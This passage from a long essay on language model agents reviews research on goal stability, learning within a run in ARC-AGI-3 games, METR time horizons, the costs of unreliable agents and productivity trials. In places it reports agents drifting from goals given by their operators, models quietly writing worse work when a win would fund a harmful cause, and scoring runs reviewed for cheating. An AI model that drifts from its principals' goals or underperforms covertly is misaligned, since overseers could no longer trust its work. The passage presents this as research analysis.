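If a language model agent reliably reaches many different goals that take many steps in some environment, the theorem implies that its policy contains a model of what will happen there, even if it was trained only on text. A critic who accepts that the agent has this ability can't also say that it only knows what people would write. But Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses this model to plan. It also doesn't show that every system containing such a model pursues goals. A weather simulation, for example, contains a model of the atmosphere but has no goals.

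### Do the goals stay the same?

If a system has a goal of its own, the goal should survive a change of wording. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AIs gaining the right to own property. Each question named two outcomes, and the model had to choose one. The researchers swapped the order of the options and combined the answers. They then gave each outcome a value μ with a spread σ, chosen to fit the formula

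P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

where Φ turns the gap into a probability using the bell curve. If x has a value of 1, y has a value of 0 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x 76% of the time.

Larger models fitted this pattern better. The researchers also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

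Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, dispute this. They gave five models survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. They also report that some of Mazeika and colleagues' main findings disappear when a model can answer that it is indifferent. The low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering* still rules out random answers, but it could come from a slight, consistent lean that looks like a firm preference when the model is forced to choose. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) also finds that models' answers depend on how researchers ask, but notes that people's answers do too. A fair test would therefore compare models' consistency with people's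 instead of expecting perfect consistency.

A model's stated preferences may have no effect on what it does, even when they are consistent. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) measured the preferences of seven models well enough to predict 94% of their new choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome each one supported. Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

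The models could have written better entries, since their entries won 77% of the time when they were urged to make an effort. Entries won 61% of the time when the model was called "world-class" instead of "skilled". When winning would fund something plainly harmful, the entry won only 40.5% of the time against one with no sponsor. The models responded to instructions, to the role they were given and to signs of harm, but their stated preferences didn't work as incentives.

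The prompts with a harmful cause only stated what a win would fund and included no instruction to do worse work. The drop in quality therefore suggests that training can give a model dispositions that affect its work and don't come from the prompt. Such a disposition needn't be a goal. The model might write worse to stop the harm, or just because the text mentions something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman's competition could distinguish these explanations if the sponsor funded the harmful cause whoever won. Poor work would then prevent nothing, so a model trying to stop the harm should write as well as usual.

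Agents can also drift from a goal given in a prompt during a long run. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave agents a goal and then pressured them towards other goals over more than 100,000 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted so little that the researchers considered their test too easy for models of its class. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent agents told to maximise the profits of a simulated hedge fund also resisted pressure. But when these agents took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued its drift instead of returning to the original goal.

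### Whose goals are they?

We would expect inherited drift if the model is playing a character. On this reading, which follows from the work of Andreas and janus, the goals belong to the character and not to the model. If the history shows a trader who has lost interest in profits, the model continues as that trader. The reading also explains why a model writes better when asked to write as a "world-class" essayist, and why a model that ranks an outcome highly in a questionnaire doesn't work harder for that outcome in a different setting.

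The role-play view has more difficulty explaining dispositions that no prompt set. Its defenders can say that training has given the model a default character, a helpful assistant who dislikes harm. That is plausible, but if the character appears whatever the prompt says and the model can't drop it, the character's goals are hard to distinguish from the model's own. The comparison with acting is also limited, because a scaffold carries out the character's commands, so an agent playing a careless engineer can delete a real database.

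The two readings predict different behavior when the character changes but the situation doesn't. Researchers could give an agent the same job in many roles, including some in which the character would have good reason to avoid a particular outcome. No prompt would mention that outcome. If the goals belong to the character, the agent should pursue the outcome in some roles and avoid it in others. If the model has a goal of its own, the agent should pursue it in every role, and should find another way when the researchers block the usual one. The evidence that the model has its own goal would be stronger still if the same internal feature represented the outcome in every role, and suppressing that feature stopped the pursuit in all of them, as suppressing "rabbit" changed the line.

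## Can language model agents learn an unfamiliar environment by acting in it?

Results from 2026 show that language model agents can now learn from the outcomes of their actions within a single run, at least in simple games. Some critics deny this, though they accept that a language model can follow a plan towards a goal. If they were right, an agent in an unfamiliar setting would keep doing what people usually do in familiar ones. It is much less clear whether an agent can retain what it learns after the run ends.

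### What the critics predicted

Sutton made the claim most bluntly in his September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel objected that a model will predict what a user will say next if asked. Sutton replied that models will answer, but "they will not change because an unexpected thing has happened". Patel pointed out that a model working on a maths problem often writes that its approach is wrong and starts again. Sutton didn't count this as learning from events. He treats mathematics as a special case, because working out what follows from assumptions doesn't require observing the world.

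Sutton also argues that the world is too large for developers to give an agent everything it needs beforehand. An agent has to learn the habits of its particular client or company on the job, and he expects language models to fail at this.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, forecast that agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from their own experience. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026) paraphrases their argument as a prediction that a system trained only to reproduce human knowledge can't reliably discover what lies beyond it. Developers now also train agents on the results of their own actions, so the prediction doesn't apply to those agents.

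In *Andrej Karpathy*, an October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy said that you can't just tell agents something and expect them to remember it. Every new run starts from the same place. He also found agents poor at anything uncommon on the internet. He had just written a small ChatGPT-like system of about 8,000 lines, with his own routine for keeping eight processors in step. Coding models kept suggesting the standard routine and misread his code as using it.

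Karpathy describes two different failures. The models didn't adapt to unusual code during a run, and even if they had, they would have forgotten what they had learned afterwards.

### Where can an agent store what it learns?

An agent can store what it learns in the model's weights (the numbers inside it), in the text of the current run, or in notes that the scaffold keeps between runs. Suppose a coding agent is working at the company where edits have no effect until someone rebuilds the program, and it discovers this after several failed tests. The discovery is now in the run's text, so the agent can use it immediately, but that text is gone when the run ends. If the agent wrote "rebuild after every edit" in a file that the scaffold adds to each new run, the next run can skip the failed tests. Otherwise, it will repeat them. The weights change only if the developer trains the model further,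 and one company's quirk is unlikely to be worth training on.

The text keeps exact details, but a context window is limited. Weights hold far more material in much less detail. Patel illustrated the difference with Llama 3, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per weight, that leaves

(70 × 10⁹ × 16) / (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.07 bits

of storage for each training token. During a run, the model keeps a working record of about 320 kilobytes for each token in the text, which is some 35 million times as much. Storage isn't the same as learning, but the comparison helps explain why Karpathy calls the weights a "hazy recollection" and the text a working memory. A model asked about a book from memory gets it roughly right, and does much better with the chapter in its text.

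Weights can hold skills that would be hard to write down, such as recognising badly organised code. But changing them is slow, and Sutton points out that training a network on something new often destroys what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Notes avoid that risk because they don't change the weights. They last as long as the file does, but they contain only what the agent wrote down, and they help only if the right note is in the model's input when it is needed.

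### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, introduced a test of learning within a run. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can use some combination of five keys, an undo button and clicks on a cell, but isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. A model reads in the prompt that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, and must then give its next action.

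The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, including conventions such as green for "go", so that knowledge from text would help as little as possible. The first level is easy and teaches the basic idea of the game, and later levels combine several ideas. The designers required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

The score depends on how few actions the player needs. If a player finishes a level in *a* actions and the human baseline is *h*, then

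level score = (h / a)²

with a cap slightly above 1 for players who beat the baseline. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more: in a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is

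(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0) / 15 = 47%

The total score is the average over all games. To save money, the testers stop a model once it has used five times the human action count on a level. At that point, finishing the level would earn it at most 4%.

To set the baseline, the foundation brought 486 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco and paid them at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had no instructions either. Ten people tried each game, and the baseline for a level is roughly the median action count among those who finished it. A game could enter the benchmark if at least two people completed every level on their first encounter. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that somebody has solved each game, but a typical person would score well below 100%.

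### From 0.5% to 100%

At the launch in March 2026, the best score by a leading language model was 0.5%. In a preview competition the year before, a small network that wasn't a language model had scored 12.58% on three hidden games by learning which actions changed the screen and trying many of them. The results at that point fitted Sutton's prediction well.

| Model | 2026 | Standard scaffold | Scaffold with the developer's own memory features |
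|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | — |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% (probably this scaffold) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The last two figures in the right-hand column come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the scaffold. The standard scores for November come from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), which quotes ARC Prize, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

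The models reach these scores without trying everything. With its developer's memory features, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize. Once a leading model has worked out the rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, although the foundation had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people even when they succeeded. Astra kept its working notes in its own shorthand. One entry recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing.

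ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a scaffold that lets the model write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat, and then a model of the moving patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what appeared on the screen. The human players had no such tools, so comparing Astra with them wouldn't be fair. But Astra's behavior is very hard to reconcile with Sutton's claim that language models don't predict what will happen and don't change when something unexpected does.

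The scores should be interpreted cautiously because the formula counts actions and ignores the computation between them. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of 55 games, while a human player cost about $13 per game before bonuses. People might also need fewer actions if they could think for much longer between them.

The games may also have been less unfamiliar than their designers intended. The foundation suspects that developers had, deliberately or not, trained models on material resembling the two earlier ARC-AGI tests. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, used the correct colour code for the puzzles in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned it. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the hidden games as much harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them, but ARC Prize now states in its testing policy that the public games are harder. A developer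 could have trained a model on thousands of similar invented games. The model would then have learned during training how to explore puzzle games, and would only have to learn each new game's rules during the run. Learning those rules would still be learning by acting, and most of the human players had presumably seen video games before too, but the model would be less certain to succeed in other kinds of environment.

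Marcus has long argued that AI needs explicit models of the world, and he was pleased to see one. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the system impressive but says the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks. ARC Prize partly agrees. Unlike an office, its games have fixed rules and definite endings, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

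### What does the scaffold contribute?

The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores comes from the scaffold, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports. The standard scaffold keeps only the notes the model chooses to write, while the other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning. But the article's title goes too far, because neither scaffold gives the model any information about how to play.

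With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning-effort setting, including none. So it could work out nearly all the games, and most of its failures in the standard scaffold came from losing its earlier thoughts. On the games it solved in both scaffolds, it used about half as many tokens with the adapter, which is consistent with it having to work out the same things again in the standard scaffold.

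But keeping the reasoning isn't enough for a weak model to do well, since GPT-5.6 Sol kept it and still scored well below half on the public games. GPT-6.2 Astra loses 30 points without the memory it was trained to use, and another model would lose a different amount.

A scaffold can also help by containing knowledge of the games. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build scaffolds around three public games, then tested the scaffolds on other games. One scaffold, from Duke University, let the model run code to search its record of past actions. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that success with such scaffolds doesn't carry over to unfamiliar games, and it kept them off the official leaderboard.

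Specially built systems have since become much better at games they haven't seen. In June 2026, the company Tufa Labs won an interim prize with a small open model that treats each game as a programming problem and runs Python code to solve it, according to ARC Prize. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December, Tufa had won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%.

The adapter seems the fairer test of whether an agent can learn by acting, because the human players kept their thoughts between moves, and a person who had to play from written notes would also do worse. However, ARC Prize believes that a future general AI should manage with visible notes alone, and a common interface does make it easier to compare companies.

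### Does the learning last?

*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) classifies ARC-AGI-3 as a test of adaptation within one task, so results on it can answer Sutton only about that kind of adaptation. Playing a game doesn't change the model's weights, and its notes from one game don't carry over to the next, so GPT-6.2 Astra starts its last game with no benefit from the earlier ones. The human players tried about nine games in a session and may well have improved along the way.

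When Patel described an agent that keeps everything it learns about its clients, Sutton answered that in a system built for continual learning, this "just goes into the weights". A commenter in the discussion of *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* replied that a whole system can learn continually even if its model doesn't. As in the dispute about agency, the answer depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If the notes file is part of the system, a coding agent that writes down the need to rebuild has learned something lasting, even though the model hasn't changed.

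In the standard scaffold, most of what the model learns about a game has to pass through its notes, so the scores give some idea of how far notes can go. The rise from 0.5% in March to 79% in November suggests that models have become much better at working from their own notes, though some of the gain must come from better reasoning. These scores only cover notes used within the same game, where nothing has changed since the model wrote them. An employee's notes have to remain useful for months while the company changes, and someone has to notice which ones are out of date.

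Notes also seem a poor substitute for practice. Karpathy compares the text of a run to what a person remembers during the day, and suspects sleep turns some of those memories into lasting changes in the brain. Language models have no equivalent process, but he suggests developers could build one by having a model review what happened, generate practice material from it and train a small set of extra weights for each user. Patel wonders whether models would learn to manage their own memory if developers trained them across many sessions at once, but Karpathy is not convinced.

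Sutton is trying to build the alternative. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* introduces Oak Lab, a company Sutton founded with a former student to make agents that learn continuously from their own experience. He says that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence and that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". The company aims to build a system with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. These are still ambitions, so they can't yet be compared with language models' scores.

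Language models have overcome part of the barrier that critics described. They now change course when something unexpected happens, and in closed games they learn the rules in fewer actions than most people who finish. But as Karpathy pointed out, each run still starts from the same weights, so an agent can carry over only what it can write down in notes and find again.

A longer version of this test could measure how much that matters. Researchers could have one agent play fifty related games in sequence, keeping its notes from game to game, while a second copy starts each game without notes. A third copy could train on its own runs after every game. If the first and third agents retain what they learn, their advantage over the second should grow with each game, measured by the number of actions they need on the opening levels. Replaying the first game at the end would show whether the third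 agent had forgotten it.

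## How long a task can agents finish, and how reliably?

In tests with precise instructions and automatic scoring, the best public agents now finish about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. In everyday research work at OpenAI, agents finish slightly fewer than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This gap comes partly from how researchers define success and task length, and partly from differences in the work itself.

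### Timing people and testing agents

An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure because it is hard to tell what a benchmark score, such as 73% on a coding test, means in practice. A time horizon is easier to interpret because most people have some idea of what a programmer can do in an hour.

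METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. METR assembles self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people take one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long.
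3. An agent attempts every task six times without help. Reviewers look for runs in which it got its score by cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to task length.
5. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length. Doubling a task's length therefore has the same effect on the odds of success whether the task takes ten minutes or ten hours. In symbols, the chance that an agent completes a task of length t is

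P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. With h = 2 hours and β = 1, the agent completes 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. With β = 2, the 80% horizon is one hour instead of half an hour.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours. An agent is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes. Repeating the same kind of work doesn't make a task longer, so METR would treat a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do one each. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts would understand.

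### From one hour to 27

The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes that August. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March felt that this was much too conservative.

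The measurements became less precise as fewer tasks remained that agents couldn't do. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had just expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, which raised the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, therefore tested agents on new, harder tasks. On tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply them by ten in a year. Growth from one hour to 27 hours over twenty months would give a doubling time of 4.2 months, but those two figures come from different tasks and aren't quite comparable. The researchers also added open-ended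 tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were weaker where the work required judgment.

### How firm are the numbers?

METR has to make many choices when it fits the curve. In a 2026 research note on how much they matter, METR names task selection as the main source of uncertainty, since a different selection can often shift a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. The shape of the curve matters too. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better. The original horizon was longer because a logistic curve flattens to fit occasional failures on very easy tasks, and the flatter curve crosses 50% later.

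The choice of tasks affected Opus 4.6's time horizon even more. Without the tasks that METR has made public, the horizon was just over 7 hours. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and the analyst suspects that Opus 4.6 is very good at the kind of optimisation problem found in several of them.

The human times are also noisy. About 80% of individual times fall within a factor of three of a task's estimated true length, and for many tasks METR has only an expert's guess. The tasks at the top of the scale are probably there partly because their estimated times are too high, which inflates the longest horizons. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

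*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates how uncertainty in the human task times affects METR's results. If the recorded times are all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon changes by a factor of 2.3. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Including them raises the horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number doesn't change how fast they grow. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals slightly more than four months of progress. The doubling time could also be wrong if stronger people timed the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

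The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, asked whether the same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks, then compared it with the human time. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

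Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential trend. They calculated an ability score for each model without reference to minutes, and after rescaling, the scores were almost identical to METR's horizons. So the graph seems to track a real increase in ability even where its labels in minutes are misleading. But they see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising at the same rate for tasks longer than about 30 hours, and agents' horizons are now close to that length.

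*BRIDGE* (2026) finds slower growth using another method. It infers a task's difficulty from models' results and converts it into human time, which avoids timing people on every new task. By this measure, the 50% horizon doubles about every six months and is only 1 to 2.5 hours for leading models released in 2025. Both methods show exponential growth, but the rate depends on the tasks and on how researchers convert difficulty into hours.

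Transformer's *Against the METR graph* makes the more basic criticism that posts about the graph often imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, although the graph measures software tasks. METR warns against this reading. Its two-hour tasks are what a new hire or freelancer with no knowledge of the project could do in two hours, and most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and much worse when evaluators judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

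### The same question inside companies

OpenAI has published figures on the tasks that its own researchers give to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from November, groups these tasks by how long they would take a person, according to the company's estimates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share that agents completed without human intervention:

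| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs a trained model for its users.

Two months earlier, another OpenAI post, *Research acceleration* (2026), announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The human direction matters because more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data needed at least one intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety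 report on one of its models, similarly finds that AI is automating some components of AI research while people remain involved, and that it has not significantly accelerated the process from end to end.

For a rough comparison with METR's results, one can treat OpenAI's two bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours and fit METR's kind of curve to them. The curve crosses 50% success at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, which is a doubling every five months. Agents were therefore improving quickly at ordinary research work too, but from a much lower level. The 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16. That estimate is uncertain because each curve is fitted to just two points, and 16 minutes is far below the shorter one, 2.8 hours. The mix of tasks also changed during the year, as researchers gave agents longer and more complex work.

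The technology writer Naam (2026) uses the company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that the famous charts badly mislead people about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. Naam extrapolates a model's expected METR horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. For the best model at the beginning of September, the extrapolated horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

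The largest of these ratios come from comparing the companies' data with a prediction that was probably too high. The predicted 80% horizon for September, 26.7 hours, is about as long as the best 50% horizon METR measured in November. For recent agents, the 80% horizon is usually between a tenth and a third of the 50% horizon, so METR's result would imply an 80% horizon of roughly 3 to 9 hours. This is still 15 to 45 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

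The two kinds of hours also differ. METR times people who have never seen the project, whereas OpenAI's hours presumably refer to its own researchers. A change that takes an experienced employee one hour might take a newcomer four, mostly spent learning how the code works, so the same job would count as one hour in OpenAI's data and four in METR's.

Some of the tasks researchers hand over may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. A researcher may ask for a fix to a problem that has none, or change their mind halfway through. Such failures have little to do with task length, and they lower an 80% horizon especially sharply. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the October success rates on the rest would be 54% and 41%, and the rough 80% horizon would double from 16 minutes to about 33. That doubling and a fourfold difference between newcomers and insiders would together shrink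 a 33-fold gap to about fourfold. The 15% and the fourfold difference are invented but plausible figures.

Naam also considers whether Anthropic, whose internal data the comparison leaves out, might be far ahead. Outsiders can't check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

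These objections weaken Naam's case against the charts more than they weaken the practical advice that follows from it. METR's graph can be accurate for self-contained tasks and still be a poor guide to what a company can delegate. A manager who delegates vague tasks that depend on local knowledge will see success rates similar to OpenAI's internal ones, whatever the reason for them.

### Does the risk of failure build up steadily?

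In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple explanation for why success falls with task length. Perhaps an agent has the same chance of failing in each successive stretch of a task. If it gets through the first T hours' worth of work half the time, it gets through the next T hours' worth half the time as well, so

P(success) = 2^(−t/T)

where T is the 50% horizon. This is LeCun's formula for compounding errors, with hours of work in place of tokens. The 80% horizon follows from setting the formula equal to 0.8:

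t = T × log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32T

or about a third of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is only one sixty-ninth of it. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, these would be 8.7 hours and 23 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

Ord's curve describes average results about as well as some alternatives. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared exponential decay with METR's logistic curve on mathematical programming puzzles. The two curves gave closely matching model rankings and similar horizons. METR's research note also tried a Weibull curve, which extends Ord's model by letting the failure rate rise or fall as a task goes on. The Weibull curve predicted results on unseen groups of tasks about as well as the logistic curve.

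The constant-failure-rate model's more specific predictions are less accurate. It implies that doubling a task's length should square the success rate. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so they should have completed about 21% of the four-to-eight-hour ones, but they completed 35%. In March the prediction would have been 5%, and the result was 13%. Opus 4.6 also deviates from this pattern. METR's curve puts its 80% horizon at a little over one hour, about a tenth of its 50% horizon. When the analyst removed its failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, the 80% horizon rose to just over 2 hours and the 50% horizon became 9 hours. That ratio is about a quarter, much closer to the third that Ord predicts.

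A mixture of easy and hard jobs would explain this pattern. Suppose T is 1 hour for half of an agent's jobs and 16 hours for the other half. Ord's formula then gives an average success rate of 50% on three-hour jobs and 39% on six-hour jobs. If all the jobs were alike, a 50% rate at three hours would mean 25% at six. Nearly all the six-hour jobs that succeed are of the easier kind. The difference between 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference code suggests that OpenAI's tasks are mixed in this way. If so, a user who knows which jobs suit the agent can rely on it for much longer jobs than its average horizon suggests.

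### Would it succeed again?

A 50% success rate could mean that an agent has an even chance on every task, or that it always completes half of them and always fails the rest. METR's results are in between. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases. The figure would have been about 60% if each run had been an independent draw at the success rate the standard curve predicts.

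This counts against a literal reading of Ord's model, in which any run can fail by chance. Mostly, the agent either can or can't do a given task. This consistency also limits what a user can gain by trying again. If an agent had an even chance on each attempt at every task, three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. If it always succeeded on a third of the tasks, never succeeded on another third, and had an even chance on each attempt at the rest, that figure would be only 62.5%. But a firm that runs the same job every night would prefer the more consistent agent, because it would succeed three times in a row on 37.5% of the tasks instead of 12.5%, and the firm could soon find out which tasks those are.

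Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues argued in 2026 that a single success rate hides such differences. They proposed separate measures for whether an agent behaves the same way across repeated runs, whether it handles small changes to a task, whether its failures are predictable, and how much damage those failures do. In their tests, success rates rose but reliability improved only slightly. Those models are now several generations old, but the distinction still matters. A user can plan around consistent failure at the same thing, but not around an agent that deletes a file in one run out of fifty.

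### When an unreliable agent pays

Whether a given success rate is good enough depends on what a failure costs and on how easily someone can spot it. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average net value of giving it a task is

net value = pV − c − r − (1 − p)mL

Here V is the value of a success, c is the cost of running the agent, r is the cost of reviewing its work, m is the chance that the review misses a failure, and L is the loss from a missed failure.

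Suppose a finished task is worth $400, the agent costs $10 to run, and a review costs $60. The reviewer misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure costs $1,000. At a success rate of 80%, the agent is worth

0.8 × 400 − 10 − 60 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 1,000 = $230

per task. At 50% it is worth $80, and at 30% it loses $20. The break-even rate is

p = (c + r + mL) / (V + mL) = 170/500 = 34%

so an agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still be worth using. With these invented costs, OpenAI's success rate for monitoring training runs would bring in $225 per task, and its rate for writing inference code would lose $45.

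The break-even rate rises from 34% to 76% if L, the cost of a missed failure, is $10,000 instead of $1,000. This helps explain why a firm might let an agent draft a report that someone will read, but not let it change the payroll system. Agents can also be expensive to run. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers' coding agents use up to $23,000 worth of computing a day.

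Review is worth paying for only if the agent fails often enough. In the original example, a review costs $60 and catches nine in ten failures, each of which would otherwise cost $1,000, so it stops being worthwhile once the agent fails less than 6.7% of the time. This calculation optimistically assumes that the reviewer stays equally alert as failures become rarer. It also assumes that failures are easy to recognise. If more reliable agents fail in more convincing ways, reviewers could miss a larger share of their failures.

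Checking an agent's work halfway can add more value than using a better agent. With the original costs, giving an agent a task as long as its 50% horizon is worth $80 on average. Suppose a person instead splits the task in two, reviews each half, and does any failed half themselves before the agent continues. The agent completes each half 71% of the time if failures arrive at a constant rate. If each half has half the value, running cost and review cost, but could still cause the full $1,000 loss, the two halves together are worth about $154. An agent working straight through would need to succeed 65% of the time to match that.

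## Do agents make the people who use them more productive?

Programmers who use agents produce far more code than before, but only somewhat more finished software. The gain is hard to measure because people judge their own speed badly, and because controlled trials require programmers to do some work without AI, which many now refuse to do.

### METR's two trials

The time measured in a randomised trial includes the time people spend instructing an agent, waiting for it and checking its work. METR ran its first such trial between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they already worked on. For each task, a random draw decided whether the developer could use AI. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

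The developers thought AI had sped them up. In a report on a later survey, METR (2026) puts their average error at 40 percentage points, which means they believed AI had cut their time by about a fifth. The measured slowdown is now out of date, since it comes from 16 people who knew their projects well and used the tools of early 2025. But the gap between felt and measured speed is still a reason to distrust anyone's estimate of how much an agent helps them.

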